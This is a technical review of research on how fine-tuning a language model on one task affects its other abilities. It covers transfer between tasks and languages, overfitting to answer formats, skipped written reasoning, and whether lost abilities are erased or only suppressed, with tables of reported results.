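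An earlier version of *Donors and Recipients*, which used eight benchmarks including maths problems, programming and a test of social bias, shows the same thing on a larger scale. It reported a slightly negative average effect and found that training on one task tended to harm the others. The table shows how training on other kinds of task changed scores on the maths problems.

| Trained on | Change in maths, in points |
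|---|---|
| Programming | −0.2 |
| Social bias | −5.7 |
| Common sense | −7.9 |
| Knowledge | −8.9 |
| Factual accuracy | −15.8 |

In that version, fine-tuning on one kind of task lowered scores on other kinds by an average of 1.8 points across all 30 results. Leaving out the results on the maths test reduces the average loss to 0.6 points, so that test accounts for most of the loss. The current version has no maths test.

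Multiple-choice training may have harmed maths because it rewards a short answer, while a maths problem usually takes several written steps. Programming answers are longer, which would fit the near-zero effect in the top row. But the choice of targets can't explain the whole difference between the two versions, because knowledge scores fell by two to four points in the earlier version and rise in the current one. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also added the Gemma models between the two versions, and these often gained on tasks they had not been trained on.

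A second reason is that a starting model may score badly because it does not answer in the expected form. The raw Llama model scored 38.5% on Pile, a test of toxic language with two equally common labels. Guessing would score 50%, so the model probably often gave no usable label. Fine-tuning on seven of the eight other sources raised this score, but the highest result was 51.1%. These appear in a matrix as seven cases of positive transfer, although none of the seven models was clearly better than guessing at recognising toxic language.

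### Weak scores and weak models

Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, studied this effect directly. They trained seven models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 4,800 four-option reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects, each answered with a single digit. They then tested the models in three other Semitic languages (Amharic, Hebrew and Maltese) and three non-Semitic ones (French, Japanese and Korean). This is transfer between languages rather than between tasks, but the experiment separates learning the answer format from learning the skill.

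The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the digits 1 to 4 straight after the question. They also tested five of the untrained models by letting them write out their reasoning first. The scores are percentages averaged over the six languages.

| Model | Before training | After Arabic training | No training, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3 | 78.8 | 86.3 |
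| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.8 | 74.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 75.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0 | 76.8 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 87.5 |

OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models gained 33.5 and 22.0 points, and no other model gained more than 2.3. The large gains had little to do with Arabic, since GPT-OSS-120B also improved by 33 points in French and 32 in Korean, compared with 22 in Amharic.

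The last column shows that both models could already do the task. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher with written reasoning and no training than it did after training. Its starting score was low because it had to name a digit immediately. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training mostly taught the models the task's format. Each language had only 100 questions, so the small changes for the other five models are mostly within sampling error. The gains for GPT-OSS are far too large to be explained by sampling error.

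Raw models and models that struggle with the required format therefore tend to show positive average transfer, because almost any question-and-answer training can correct the fault. This probably explains part of the benefit Harada and colleagues found from Alpaca and UltraChat, since all their starting models were raw. It doesn't explain why FLAN harmed the same models. FLAN's answers are often only a word or phrase, and a model that learned to answer so briefly would score worse on tests of conversation and step-by-step maths.

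### When the starting model already knows the format

The gains should be narrower when the starting model already answers in the right form. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) tested models on decisions such as which department should handle a customer's message. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing a reply. Li and Wagle found that ordinary language models could do the same without training.

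They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on three datasets. One contained only intent classification, which means working out what a customer wants. The others added reasoning questions and long documents. Banking77 tests intent classification with 77 options, and JevBench is a varied set of 231 decisions. The table gives starting scores in percent, then changes in points.

| Training data | Training steps | Banking77 | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | JevBench |
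|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 0 | 69.0 | 77.1 | 47.1 | 81.4 |
| Intent only | 2,984 | +7.7 | −4.0 | −3.9 | −6.5 |
| Intent and reasoning | 938 | +4.9 | +0.8 | −1.0 | −4.3 |
| Intent, reasoning and long documents | 375 | +6.2 | +0.2 | −1.2 | −1.3 |

Li and Wagle conclude that fine-tuning improves a model only on the kinds of task it was trained on. They describe scores on knowledge tests as almost flat. This is true of MMLU for the two mixed datasets, but training on intent alone lowered the MMLU score by 4.0 points.

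The model trained only on intent also said "yes" in 49 of JevBench's yes-or-no decisions instead of 36. The researchers blame the narrow data. However, this model trained for about eight times as many steps as the one trained on all three kinds of data, so longer training may have caused part of the harm. The JevBench score fell by 15 questions, and the 95% interval for the change is −14.0 to +1.0 points if the two scores are treated as separate samples.

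A low starting score on the trained task did not guarantee gains on other tasks. Training Qwen3-0.6B on intent classification alone raised its score on Banking77, which has 77 intents, by 41.8 points from 22.2%, but lowered its scores on MMLU by 1.6 points and JevBench by 3.0.

### Label proportions and answer length

Two datasets for the same task can have different side effects because their labels occur in different proportions. In Flipkart, 81.2% of the reviews are positive, 13.9% negative and 4.9% neutral, so a model that called every review positive would score 81.2%. The models trained on IMDB and on toxic language scored 85.6% and 83.9% on Flipkart, so much of their gain of more than 20 points could come from answering "positive" more often.

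The same arithmetic may explain the collapse after MNLI training. "Neutral" is one of MNLI's three labels and one of Flipkart's. A model that labeled every Flipkart review neutral would score 4.9%, close to the MNLI model's 5.9%.

Krishna and colleagues tested the effect of label proportions by making a second version of Flipkart in which half the reviews were negative. The model scored 77.2% on IMDB after training on the original version and 57.8% after training on the balanced one, although both versions had the same task and source of reviews.

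Length may be part of the reason. Flipkart's negative reviews are longer than its positive ones, so the model could have learned to label long texts negative. That rule would produce many wrong answers on IMDB, where positive and negative reviews have similar lengths. Balancing the labels appeared to raise the score on the toxic-language test from 39.1% to 50.1%, but the paper's main matrix gives the original model 49.1% on that test, which would make the gain only one point.

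The length of the answers in the training data can also carry over. Training on Goat, a dataset of short arithmetic problems, raised the GSM8K score by 3.6 points, while training on Magicoder raised it by 9.4, although Magicoder contains code. Krishna and colleagues point out that Magicoder's answers are closer in length to worked maths solutions, and that models trained on one kind of written answer tend to produce answers whose length falls between that of their earlier answers and that of the training data. The comparison does not isolate length, because Goat also tests calculation with large numbers, while GSM8K tests whether the model can turn a story into a calculation.

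Even training models to classify reviews raised their GSM8K scores, by 3.0 to 4.8 points. The largest gain has a 95% interval of +2.3 to +7.3 points, given GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The researchers think this training made the models better at following the grammar of a word problem. They also noticed that the trained models were less likely to stop before finishing a solution, which is a simpler explanation.

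Whether the labels are correct may matter little for such side effects. A model trained on deliberately mislabelled Amazon reviews scored 4.0% on GSM8K, compared with 3.3% for one trained on the correct labels, a difference within sampling error. This evidence is weak, though, because the Amazon model scored 13.0% on the same test in the main matrix, so something else about the set-up must have changed.

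### Why transfer is not symmetric

Transfer from task A to task B can differ in size from transfer from B to A, and one can help while the other harms. Each row below gives the change in points for both directions.

| Tasks A and B | Train on A, test on B | Train on B, test on A |
|---|---|---|
| Code and maths (Krishna and colleagues) | +9.4 | −1.1 |
| Flipkart reviews and maths (Krishna and colleagues) | +4.8 | −17.5 |
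| ARC and Global-MMLU-Lite (Dymkiewicz and colleagues) | +3.1 | +0.1 |

One cause is that a task may include much of another but also require skills the other doesn't teach. Writing a program that works out a total and solving a maths problem both require the right calculation in the right order, but practising maths solutions doesn't teach the rules of a programming language. This would explain the results for code and maths, although no one has tested it on these datasets.

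The starting scores also differ. The raw Llama model scored 9.8% on GSM8K and 63.6% on Flipkart, so training could lower the GSM8K score by at most 9.8 points but the Flipkart score by up to 63.6. Even if maths and reviews interfered with each other equally, the fall would look larger on Flipkart.

The form of the answer also matters. A model that has learned to write long solutions may fail to give a one-word label. But learning to give labels does not necessarily stop a model from writing at length. Krishna and colleagues found that training on classification mostly left the length of other answers unchanged.

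Transfer between languages follows a similar pattern. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that training in Hindi or Bengali helped other languages noticeably more than training in other languages helped Hindi or Bengali. Training in English helped Bengali more than training in Hindi did, even though Hindi is more closely related to Bengali, so similarity between languages was not decisive either.

### Does similarity predict transfer?

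Most measures of similarity between two tasks give the same value in either order, so they can't explain why training on task A might help with task B while training on B harms A. The alignment ratio for SQL queries avoids this problem because it also depends on the starting model.

Text similarity poorly predicts even the average effect. Harada and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares words in context, to measure how close each training dataset was in meaning to each test. The score's correlation with the gain was 0.112, which is not statistically significant and explains about 1% of the variation. If the calculation used all 120 pairs of dataset and test, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.29, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

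Krishna and colleagues also found that similarity between datasets could be a poor guide to whether training on one would help. Training on MNLI, one of the datasets most similar to MetaMath, did not improve GSM8K scores, while training on Flipkart helped even though its style was very different from MetaMath's. Broad subject area is still somewhat useful for prediction, since maths data raised maths scores in both studies, but finer differences in similarity add little.

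In the Arabic study, languages related to Arabic didn't gain more either. After adjusting for starting scores, Haj Ahmed and colleagues found that the Semitic languages gained 8.2 points less than the others. Sharing a type of script with Arabic made no clear difference.

Researchers have also compared what happens inside the models. *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning* (ICLR 2026) uses small models trained on geometric tasks about real cities, such as giving the distance between two of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on one task to add invented cities, and tested whether the models could use the new cities in the other tasks.

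One study compared tasks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when cities that lie close together in one model's internal activations also lie close together in another's. Tasks that produced similar internal maps tended to transfer better, but CKA predicted only part of the variation in transfer. A longer paper on such models, *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), describes the relationship as weak.

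Some tasks harmed the others when the models trained on several at once. The most divergent task was distance. Including divergent tasks in the fine-tuning data made the errors in reading the new cities' positions from the model's activations nearly ten times as large. The new cities seemed to end up in a separate part of the model's internal space instead of on its existing map. The problem disappeared when these invented cities were in the training data from the start, so their locations did not cause it. These are tiny models in an artificial world, and no one has yet shown that the same measure works for tasks such as text-to-SQL.

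### Do perplexity and starting scores predict transfer?

The best predictor in the study by Harada and colleagues was perplexity, a measure of how improbable the starting model finds the training text. It is calculated from the average loss per token, L:

perplexity = exp(L)

For the three-token answer in the first section, the loss was 0.34, so the perplexity was 1.4. A perplexity of 1 would mean the model gave every token a probability of 100%. Datasets with lower perplexity led to larger gains across many models and tests.

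Low perplexity may help because familiar text requires smaller changes to the model, which fits the earlier finding that unfamiliar tokens do more damage. UltraChat's low perplexity may also reflect that ChatGPT models wrote it, since text written by one language model is often easy for another to predict. The benefit could therefore come from UltraChat's full, conversational replies rather than their low perplexity. Perplexity also gives each dataset a single value for a given model, so it can be used to rank possible sources but can't be used to predict which targets each source will help.

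In the Arabic study, starting scores predict transfer only weakly outside the two GPT-OSS models. They explain 48% of the variation in gains across all the results, but only about 14% across the 30 results from the other models, where a starting score 10 points lower goes with an extra gain of only half a point. Qwen3-8B, for example, had plenty of room to improve on Amharic but scored 44% both before and after training, probably because its problem was the language, which practice in Arabic did not fix.

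In the earlier version of *Donors and Recipients*, starting scores explained less than 5% of the variation in gains. A low score therefore predicts a large gain only if the training corrects what caused it, such as a wrong answer format. A developer can check for this beforehand by giving the starting model a few examples in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning. If the score rises sharply, fine-tuning on an unrelated task with the same format may also raise the score.

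Results from one model only partly predict results from another. In that earlier version, Dymkiewicz and colleagues ranked the other tasks by how much each gained from a given source and compared the rankings between models. For tasks in the same language, two models typically agreed on the order of about 63% of task pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Harada and colleagues found more agreement, with five underlying patterns accounting for over 90% of the variation across their models, data and tests. Their models were closer in size and all raw, and their datasets differed more from one another, which would make the patterns easier to see.

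Fine-tuning can generalise differently even across models with the same design and training data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) uses a similar world of 5,175 cities and repeats the pretraining 278 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. As the title states, the internal representation each model happens to form in pretraining determines how well fine-tuning generalises. A prediction based only on the source and target tasks would be the same for all 278 models.

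## What does it mean to overfit to a task's patterns?

A model overfits to a task's patterns when it learns the task's output forms and habits so strongly that it uses them where they don't fit. The term can refer to four failures. A model may answer in its trained form when the user asked for another, use constructions as often as its training data did, ignore instructions and examples in the prompt, or stop writing out its reasoning. Researchers have directly observed wrong forms and missing reasoning by counting them in models' replies. The evidence that models copy the frequency of constructions or ignore prompts is less complete.

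### How it differs from ordinary overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new examples of the same task. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) distinguishes this from over-specialisation, in which a model uses the format of its training task even where that format is inappropriate. Over-specialisation often appears early in training and may leave the model's deeper knowledge intact. A text-to-SQL model could therefore do well on new SQL questions and still answer every question about a table with an SQL query.

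Both problems can occur in the same training run. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the loss on held-back examples typically began to rise after two passes through the data, while scores on the trained task did not fall. Instruction following got worse with more passes in about half the cases. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a support task, its IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. A developer who checked only the trained task's score would have missed both problems.

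### What would confirm each claim?

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong form | Replies have the right content in the trained form | Replies have the requested form but the wrong content |
| Copied frequencies | Changing how common a construction is in training changes how often the model uses it elsewhere | The model starts overusing constructions that are rare in training |
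| Ignored prompt | New instructions or examples affect replies less than before training | They affect replies as much as before |
| Missing reasoning | The model reasons in writing less often but is still accurate when it does | It reasons as often as before and still loses accuracy |

Suppose that a SQL-tuned model sees the ferry table and this question: do the North-route ferries built after 2010 have more than 500 seats in total? They have 530, so the answer is "Yes". An exact-match scorer accepts only that word, while a lenient judge accepts any reply with the right meaning. These invented outputs show the four failures:

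| Failure | Output | Exact match | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong form | `SELECT SUM(seats) > 500 FROM ferries WHERE route = 'North' AND year_built > 2010;` | Wrong | Probably right |
| Copied frequencies | "No, there are only 2." | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ignored prompt | "Yes", although the prompt says to leave out Cedar | Wrong | Wrong |
| Missing reasoning | "No" | Wrong | Wrong |

In the second row, the model counted ferries instead of adding their seats, because counting was more common in its training data. In the third, leaving out Cedar reduces the total to 210, so the correct answer becomes "No". In the last, the model guessed without adding. Such guesses would be right about half the time, so one question might not reveal the problem.

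Of the four failures, only the wrong form gets different marks from exact match and a lenient judge. If a score drops under exact match but not under a lenient judge, the form of the replies is probably the cause. If it drops under both, researchers can't tell from the scores which of the other three failures occurred, so they have to read the replies or change the prompt. Exact match would also reject "320 + 210 = 530, so yes", so a model could score higher by leaving out its reasoning.

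### Does the trained form appear where it doesn't fit?

*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) reports an early demonstration. The researchers trained Google's mT5, with 13 billion weights, on RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another and allows only the answers "True" and "False". They then gave the model trivia questions, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also answered "True" or "False" more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German.

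To find out when the model learned the form, the researchers shuffled the RTE labels. The model could still learn from the shuffled data to write "True" or "False", but not which was correct. At the start of training, the gradients from the shuffled and the real data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2. The earliest changes to the weights therefore mostly taught the model the form.

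Their method, ProMoT, tries to keep the form out of the weights:

1. The trainers freeze the model and train a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input. The vectors need not correspond to real words.
2. They freeze the soft prompt, leave it in place and train the model's weights.
3. For tasks that need another form of answer, they remove the soft prompt.

In the second step, the soft prompt already makes the model answer "True" or "False", so the weights have less need to learn that format. The table shows scores with one example in the prompt. The tests use different scales, so only scores within a row are comparable.

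| Test | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the trained task, no example) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CB (similar to RTE) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| WebQuestions | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on RTE improved performance on CB, which has the same form, but ruined it on tasks with other forms. ProMoT prevented most of this damage, though with four examples in the prompt, the German translation score still fell from 8.8 to 3.7, compared with 0.0 after ordinary fine-tuning.

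ProMoT might work partly because the soft prompt leaves the weights less to learn. The soft prompt alone reached 91.3% on RTE. But the weights clearly learned something useful about translation when Wang and colleagues trained on English-to-French instead. ProMoT raised the German score from 8.8 to 15.6, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.2. Training the soft prompt and the weights together did not work, and the RTE model scored only 0.8 on TriviaQA.

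Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found the same failure in Llama 2 7B. After training on sentiment or other classification tasks, the model scored almost zero on writing summaries and questions because it mostly wrote labels. All the prompts began with the same symbols, so the model may have mistaken the new tasks for the old one. When the researchers changed the prompts, a model trained on Amazon reviews wrote summaries again but still could not write questions.

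Yang and colleagues also report that training on writing tasks generally did not harm classification. The scoring may partly explain this contrast, because they compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model could not be marked wrong for writing a summary instead of a label. Their learning rate was also very high, at 0.002, twice the LoRA rate that halved LLaMA's IFEval score in Deng and Mihalcea's runs.

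More recent results suggest that skills are often only partly tied to the answer form used in training. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3.5 models and Mistral 7B on six tasks. They wrote the answers in four forms, such as a bare answer or a JSON field, trained a separate copy on each, and tested every copy in all four. Training raised the score in the trained form by at least 10 points in 70 cases, including some from a repeat of the smallest model's runs. In 20 of these 70 cases, the average gain in the other forms was less than a fifth as large.

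In one of those 20 cases, training on RTE raised accuracy by more than 40 points in the trained form and hardly at all in the others. Even before training, changing the form could move a model's accuracy on science questions by up to 70 points. Training may therefore have fixed a weakness in one form while the model had little to gain in the others, so the difference does not mean that training harmed the model in those other forms.

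*From Style to Facts* (2025) found that fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 models tended to be more accurate when the test matched the form of the training data. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily prevent this dependence on form. In *SATQuest* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning on logic puzzles in mathematical notation improved little on equivalent puzzles in other notations. When given a machine-readable version, it wrote long but flawed reasoning in the mathematical style.

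### Does the model copy the training data's frequencies?

The best evidence of overfitting to a task's patterns is that Rafiei and colleagues' models shifted towards BIRD's uses of `SUM` and `COUNT`, although copying can't explain every change the researchers counted. Krishna and colleagues came closer to an experiment when they changed the proportions of labels in Flipkart, but they reported accuracy rather than how often the model gave each label.

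Supervised fine-tuning also makes a model's outputs less varied, as *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) discusses. This would happen if a model overused the most common constructions in its training data. But a model that used each construction exactly as often as the data does would produce outputs as varied as the data, so lower diversity is weak evidence that a model has copied those frequencies.

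A better test would use two versions of the same SQL dataset, one with `COUNT(*)` wherever possible and the other with an equivalent count of a named column. Researchers could train the same model separately on each version, then count how often the two resulting models use each construction on a new dataset. If each model favored the construction it was trained on, it would be copying that pattern from its training data. The copying would be harmless if both models were equally accurate.

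### Does the model ignore new instructions?

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer with the words up, down, left and right, then tested them with a prompt that required digits instead, such as 1 for up. They repeated the test with a scorer that accepted only the old words, even though the prompt still required digits.

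| Model and training | Original commands | Digits requested and required | Digits requested, old words required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed commands | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Llama, fixed commands | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama, varied commands | 91% | 91% | 0% |

The models trained on fixed commands could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the new command names. This is direct evidence for both the wrong form and the ignored instruction. The last two rows suggest that this happened because ignoring the list of commands did not raise the loss when the commands never changed during training. The models had to read the list when the researchers gave the commands different random names in each example.

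The explanation fits Llama but not Qwen in a second game, General Points, where players combine four cards to make 24. Face cards counted as 10 in training and as 5 in the test. Llama's score fell from 71% to 0%, but it was 68% when face cards were still scored as 10. Qwen's score fell from 61% to 23%, and was only 1% under the old value, so Qwen had not simply kept using the old rule. Varied training still raised Qwen's score under the new value to 71%.

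### Can the model still learn from examples in the prompt?

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two LLaMA models on Spider questions with no examples in the prompt, then tested whether adding examples still helped. The table gives execution accuracy on Spider, in percent, with examples that included the schema, question and query.

| Model | No examples | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
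| LLaMA 7B, before | 13.0 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA 7B, after | 66.7 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaMA 13B, before | 20.3 | 33.8 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| LLaMA 13B, after | 67.0 | 67.1 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

Examples helped both models before fine-tuning but not afterwards. The smaller model's score dropped 5.3 points with one example (95% interval −9.4 to −1.2, based on 1,034 test questions). The larger model's score dropped 2.0 points with five examples, which is within sampling error.

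The researchers suggest that the models had overfitted to prompts without examples. A simpler explanation for the missing gains is that the models had already learned in training what the examples could show, such as how to write a Spider query. This does not explain why the smaller model got worse, but the longer, unfamiliar prompts might. The test used only text-to-SQL, so it does not show whether the models could still learn a different task from examples. Yang and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuned models gained little from examples of the task they had trained on.

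Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using facts in the prompt. In *New News* (2025), a model learned to answer questions from memory about invented news. As its answers improved, it sometimes became worse at answering the same questions when the prompt included the news.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows mathematically how such a trade-off can arise in a simplified model that predicts a number from d inputs. After pretraining, the model can use examples in the prompt to work out the rule relating the inputs to the number. Fine-tuning then teaches it one rule, θ₀, using prompts without examples.

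Let E be the error, beyond unavoidable noise, of a model that always predicts zero:

E = θ₀ᵀΣθ₀

Here Σ describes how the inputs vary together. The table gives the error beyond noise for each kind of training, assuming that a prompt with examples contains an unlimited number of them.

| Training | No examples | Examples of the trained rule | Examples of the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | E | 0 | 0 |
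| Fine-tuning all attention weights | 0 | E | E |
| Fine-tuning the value matrix only | 2E/(d + 4) | E/(d + 4)² | E/(d + 4)² |
| Value matrix, also using prompts with examples | 2E/(d + 4) | 0 | 4E/(d + 4)² |

The value matrix controls what information the attention layer passes on, while the other attention weights control which parts of the prompt that information comes from. With six inputs, training only the value matrix leaves 20% of E without examples and 1% with them. Adding examples during training removes the remaining error on the trained rule but raises the error on the opposite rule to 4%. The theory predicts a much larger loss from full fine-tuning than Gao and colleagues measured, so it is more useful for explaining how the loss can happen than for estimating its size.

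A model trained with examples in its prompts may still use them poorly. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares ways of choosing those examples across 32 combinations of model and test, including text-to-SQL. Models trained with random examples gained little from relevant examples later. Models trained with very similar examples tended to copy from them and did worse when no close match was available. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems. As with the Sokoban commands, the models learned to use the parts of the prompt that had helped them during training.

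### Does the model stop reasoning in writing?

Training on short answers can sharply reduce how much a model writes. Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 12 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 78.0% to between 16.5% and 22.0%, depending on how they selected the training data. The trained models typically replied in about 20 characters.

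A short limit on reply length can hide this loss. With a limit of 192 tokens, the starting model reached the limit before finishing most of its solutions and scored 19.5%, about the same as the trained models. For the 9B model, training appeared to raise the score from 1.0% to 14.0% under this limit, but with 768 tokens, the same training lowered the score from 24.0% to 14.5%.

Short replies suggest that a model has stopped reasoning, but they don't show that the missing reasoning caused the errors. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested this more directly in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning section, then counted how often each model wrote a complete reasoning section before its answer.

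Qwen3-8B did so on only 60% of GSM8K problems after training. It got 80% of all the problems right, and 98% of those on which it still reasoned. Its accuracy on the rest must therefore have been about 53%:

(80 − 0.60 × 98) / 0.40 ≈ 53

Some of this gap may be because the model skipped its reasoning on harder problems. A second experiment is stronger evidence. The training examples contained an empty reasoning section, so training taught the model to leave it empty. When Twist and colleagues excluded the empty section from the loss, Qwen kept reasoning on most maths problems and its accuracy changed little.

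The effect differed between models. After ordinary fine-tuning, Nemotron-7B still reasoned on nearly all the maths problems but stopped reasoning on the chemistry questions. Olmo-3-7B mostly failed by leaving its reasoning unfinished. Llama-R1-8B reasoned more often when the researchers excluded the empty section from the loss. Its maths accuracy still fell, even on problems where it reasoned, so missing reasoning can't explain the whole drop.

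### Which claims have direct evidence?

The evidence is most direct for replies that take the wrong form or lack reasoning, because researchers counted both problems and reduced them by changing the training. The Sokoban results also show directly that models can ignore new instructions. The claim that models stop learning from examples rests mostly on falling scores. Copied frequencies appear in SQL queries, but it is uncertain how many errors they cause.

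None of these experiments tested a SQL-tuned model on table questions, but missing reasoning is a plausible cause of at least one of the drops on CRT-QA. Llama-R1-8B appears to be the same DeepSeek model that dropped the most on CRT-QA, and after training on examples with no reasoning section, it reasoned on only 58% of maths problems. Stoisser and colleagues could test this explanation by counting how often their models reasoned before and after SQL training, and how many of the wrong answers were SQL queries.

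## Is the lost ability erased or only unused?

Fine-tuned models often keep abilities that they no longer show. Facts and skills that disappear early in training can return after brief retraining, sometimes on data that does not contain them. Recovery is often incomplete, though, and long training can damage the internal features that an ability depends on.

Fine-tuning can suppress an ability, leaving it in the weights but unused, or erase the ability by overwriting it. Either one can produce the same low score, so researchers need other tests to tell them apart.

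### Three kinds of test

| Test | Result that favours suppression | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | The ability returns with no change to the weights | A failure proves little, since another wording might work |
| Retrain briefly | The ability returns faster than a model without it could learn it | The retraining may teach the ability afresh |
| Alter part of the network | Undoing a small part of the training restores the ability | An added part may supply the ability itself |

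*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) used the first test. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites it as finding that a different prompt can restore lost abilities. But Yang and colleagues' review-trained Llama 2 model regained only one of two writing skills this way.

Retraining is a fair test of whether an ability was erased only if the new data don't reveal the answers. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applies this rule to models after researchers have tried to remove their knowledge of a concept. The retraining text discusses the concept but leaves out direct answers to the test questions, so any recovered accuracy suggests that the knowledge was still in the model.

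Skills are harder to test than facts. Suppose a model fine-tuned on SQL gets worse at answering questions about tables, then recovers after training on 100 such questions. Those examples may have taught it the skill again, even if the test uses different tables. To check, a researcher would need to train a comparable model that never had the skill on the same examples and see whether it learns more slowly.

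Retraining on unrelated data can also restore a lost ability. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models that seemed to have lost their mathematical ability recovered it after brief training on chat replies from non-mathematical sources. Those replies are very unlikely to have taught the models mathematics.

### Facts that return after retraining

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues tested this with invented people, so that they knew exactly which facts a model had seen. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them, such as a person's date of birth. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

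The model's accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps. To see what remained, the researchers saved copies of the model at many points in training, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those from the end of training scored 96%. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the model must have kept almost all of these facts.

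The 10% figure requires only the first token of an answer to be right, while the 96% figure requires the whole answer to match, so the gap would be at least as large if both were scored the same way.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model lost its task alignment, meaning its ability to apply what it knows to the task. In its first 150 steps, the new training changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the training that had taught the model to answer the old questions, which suggests that it began by undoing that earlier training.

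The layers nearest the input seemed to matter most, so the researchers froze them during the new training. With seven layers frozen, and training stopped once the model had learned the new facts, accuracy on the old questions was 44%, compared with 11% after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in 20% of the old questions worked better, giving 77%. However, when the researchers used fine-tuning to edit facts in Llama 3 8B, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%, probably because training could change fewer of the model's weights.

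### What hides the old facts?

Palit and colleagues found a case in which forgotten facts returned without retraining on them. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group had its own lists of home towns, employers and other details. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from B's lists.

Recall of the facts in group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly returned as the model learned them, then slowly declined. Group A never appeared in the new training, so the partial recovery could not have come from relearning.

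The explanation starts with what the questions have in common. All questions about home towns use similar wording, so an update for one person also affects the others. Early in fine-tuning, the model can lower its loss by favouring every town on B's list, and this pushes the old answers the same way. For an old fact a, Palit and colleagues split the change in the scores of the possible answers (their logits) into two parts:

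change in scores = c + vₐ

Here c is the average change for all of group A's facts of the same kind, and vₐ is the rest of the change for that one fact. Suppose a model gives Boston a score of 6, Denver 4 and Lyon 3 for someone from Boston. Lyon is on B's list, and fine-tuning adds 5 to its score for everyone. The model now answers Lyon, with a score of 8, but it still ranks Boston above Denver. Subtracting the shared 5 from Lyon's score restores the right answer.

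When the researchers subtracted the shared shift, c, in the real model, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline was left. So the shift hid the facts, while the changes specific to each fact gradually erased them. Later training removed much of the shift even without this subtraction, because a large shift made it harder for the model to tell the new people apart.

Researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Its recall of real facts collapsed and then recovered after fine-tuning on invented people, but never recovered after fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

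The edit didn't teach the model any facts, so the old facts it restored must already have been in the weights. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but it did more than undo the training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version had when it was equally accurate on the new ones.

### Tool use in Goedel-Prover

In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how a much larger model, Goedel-Prover-V2, lost a skill. The model writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Its developers made it by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics.

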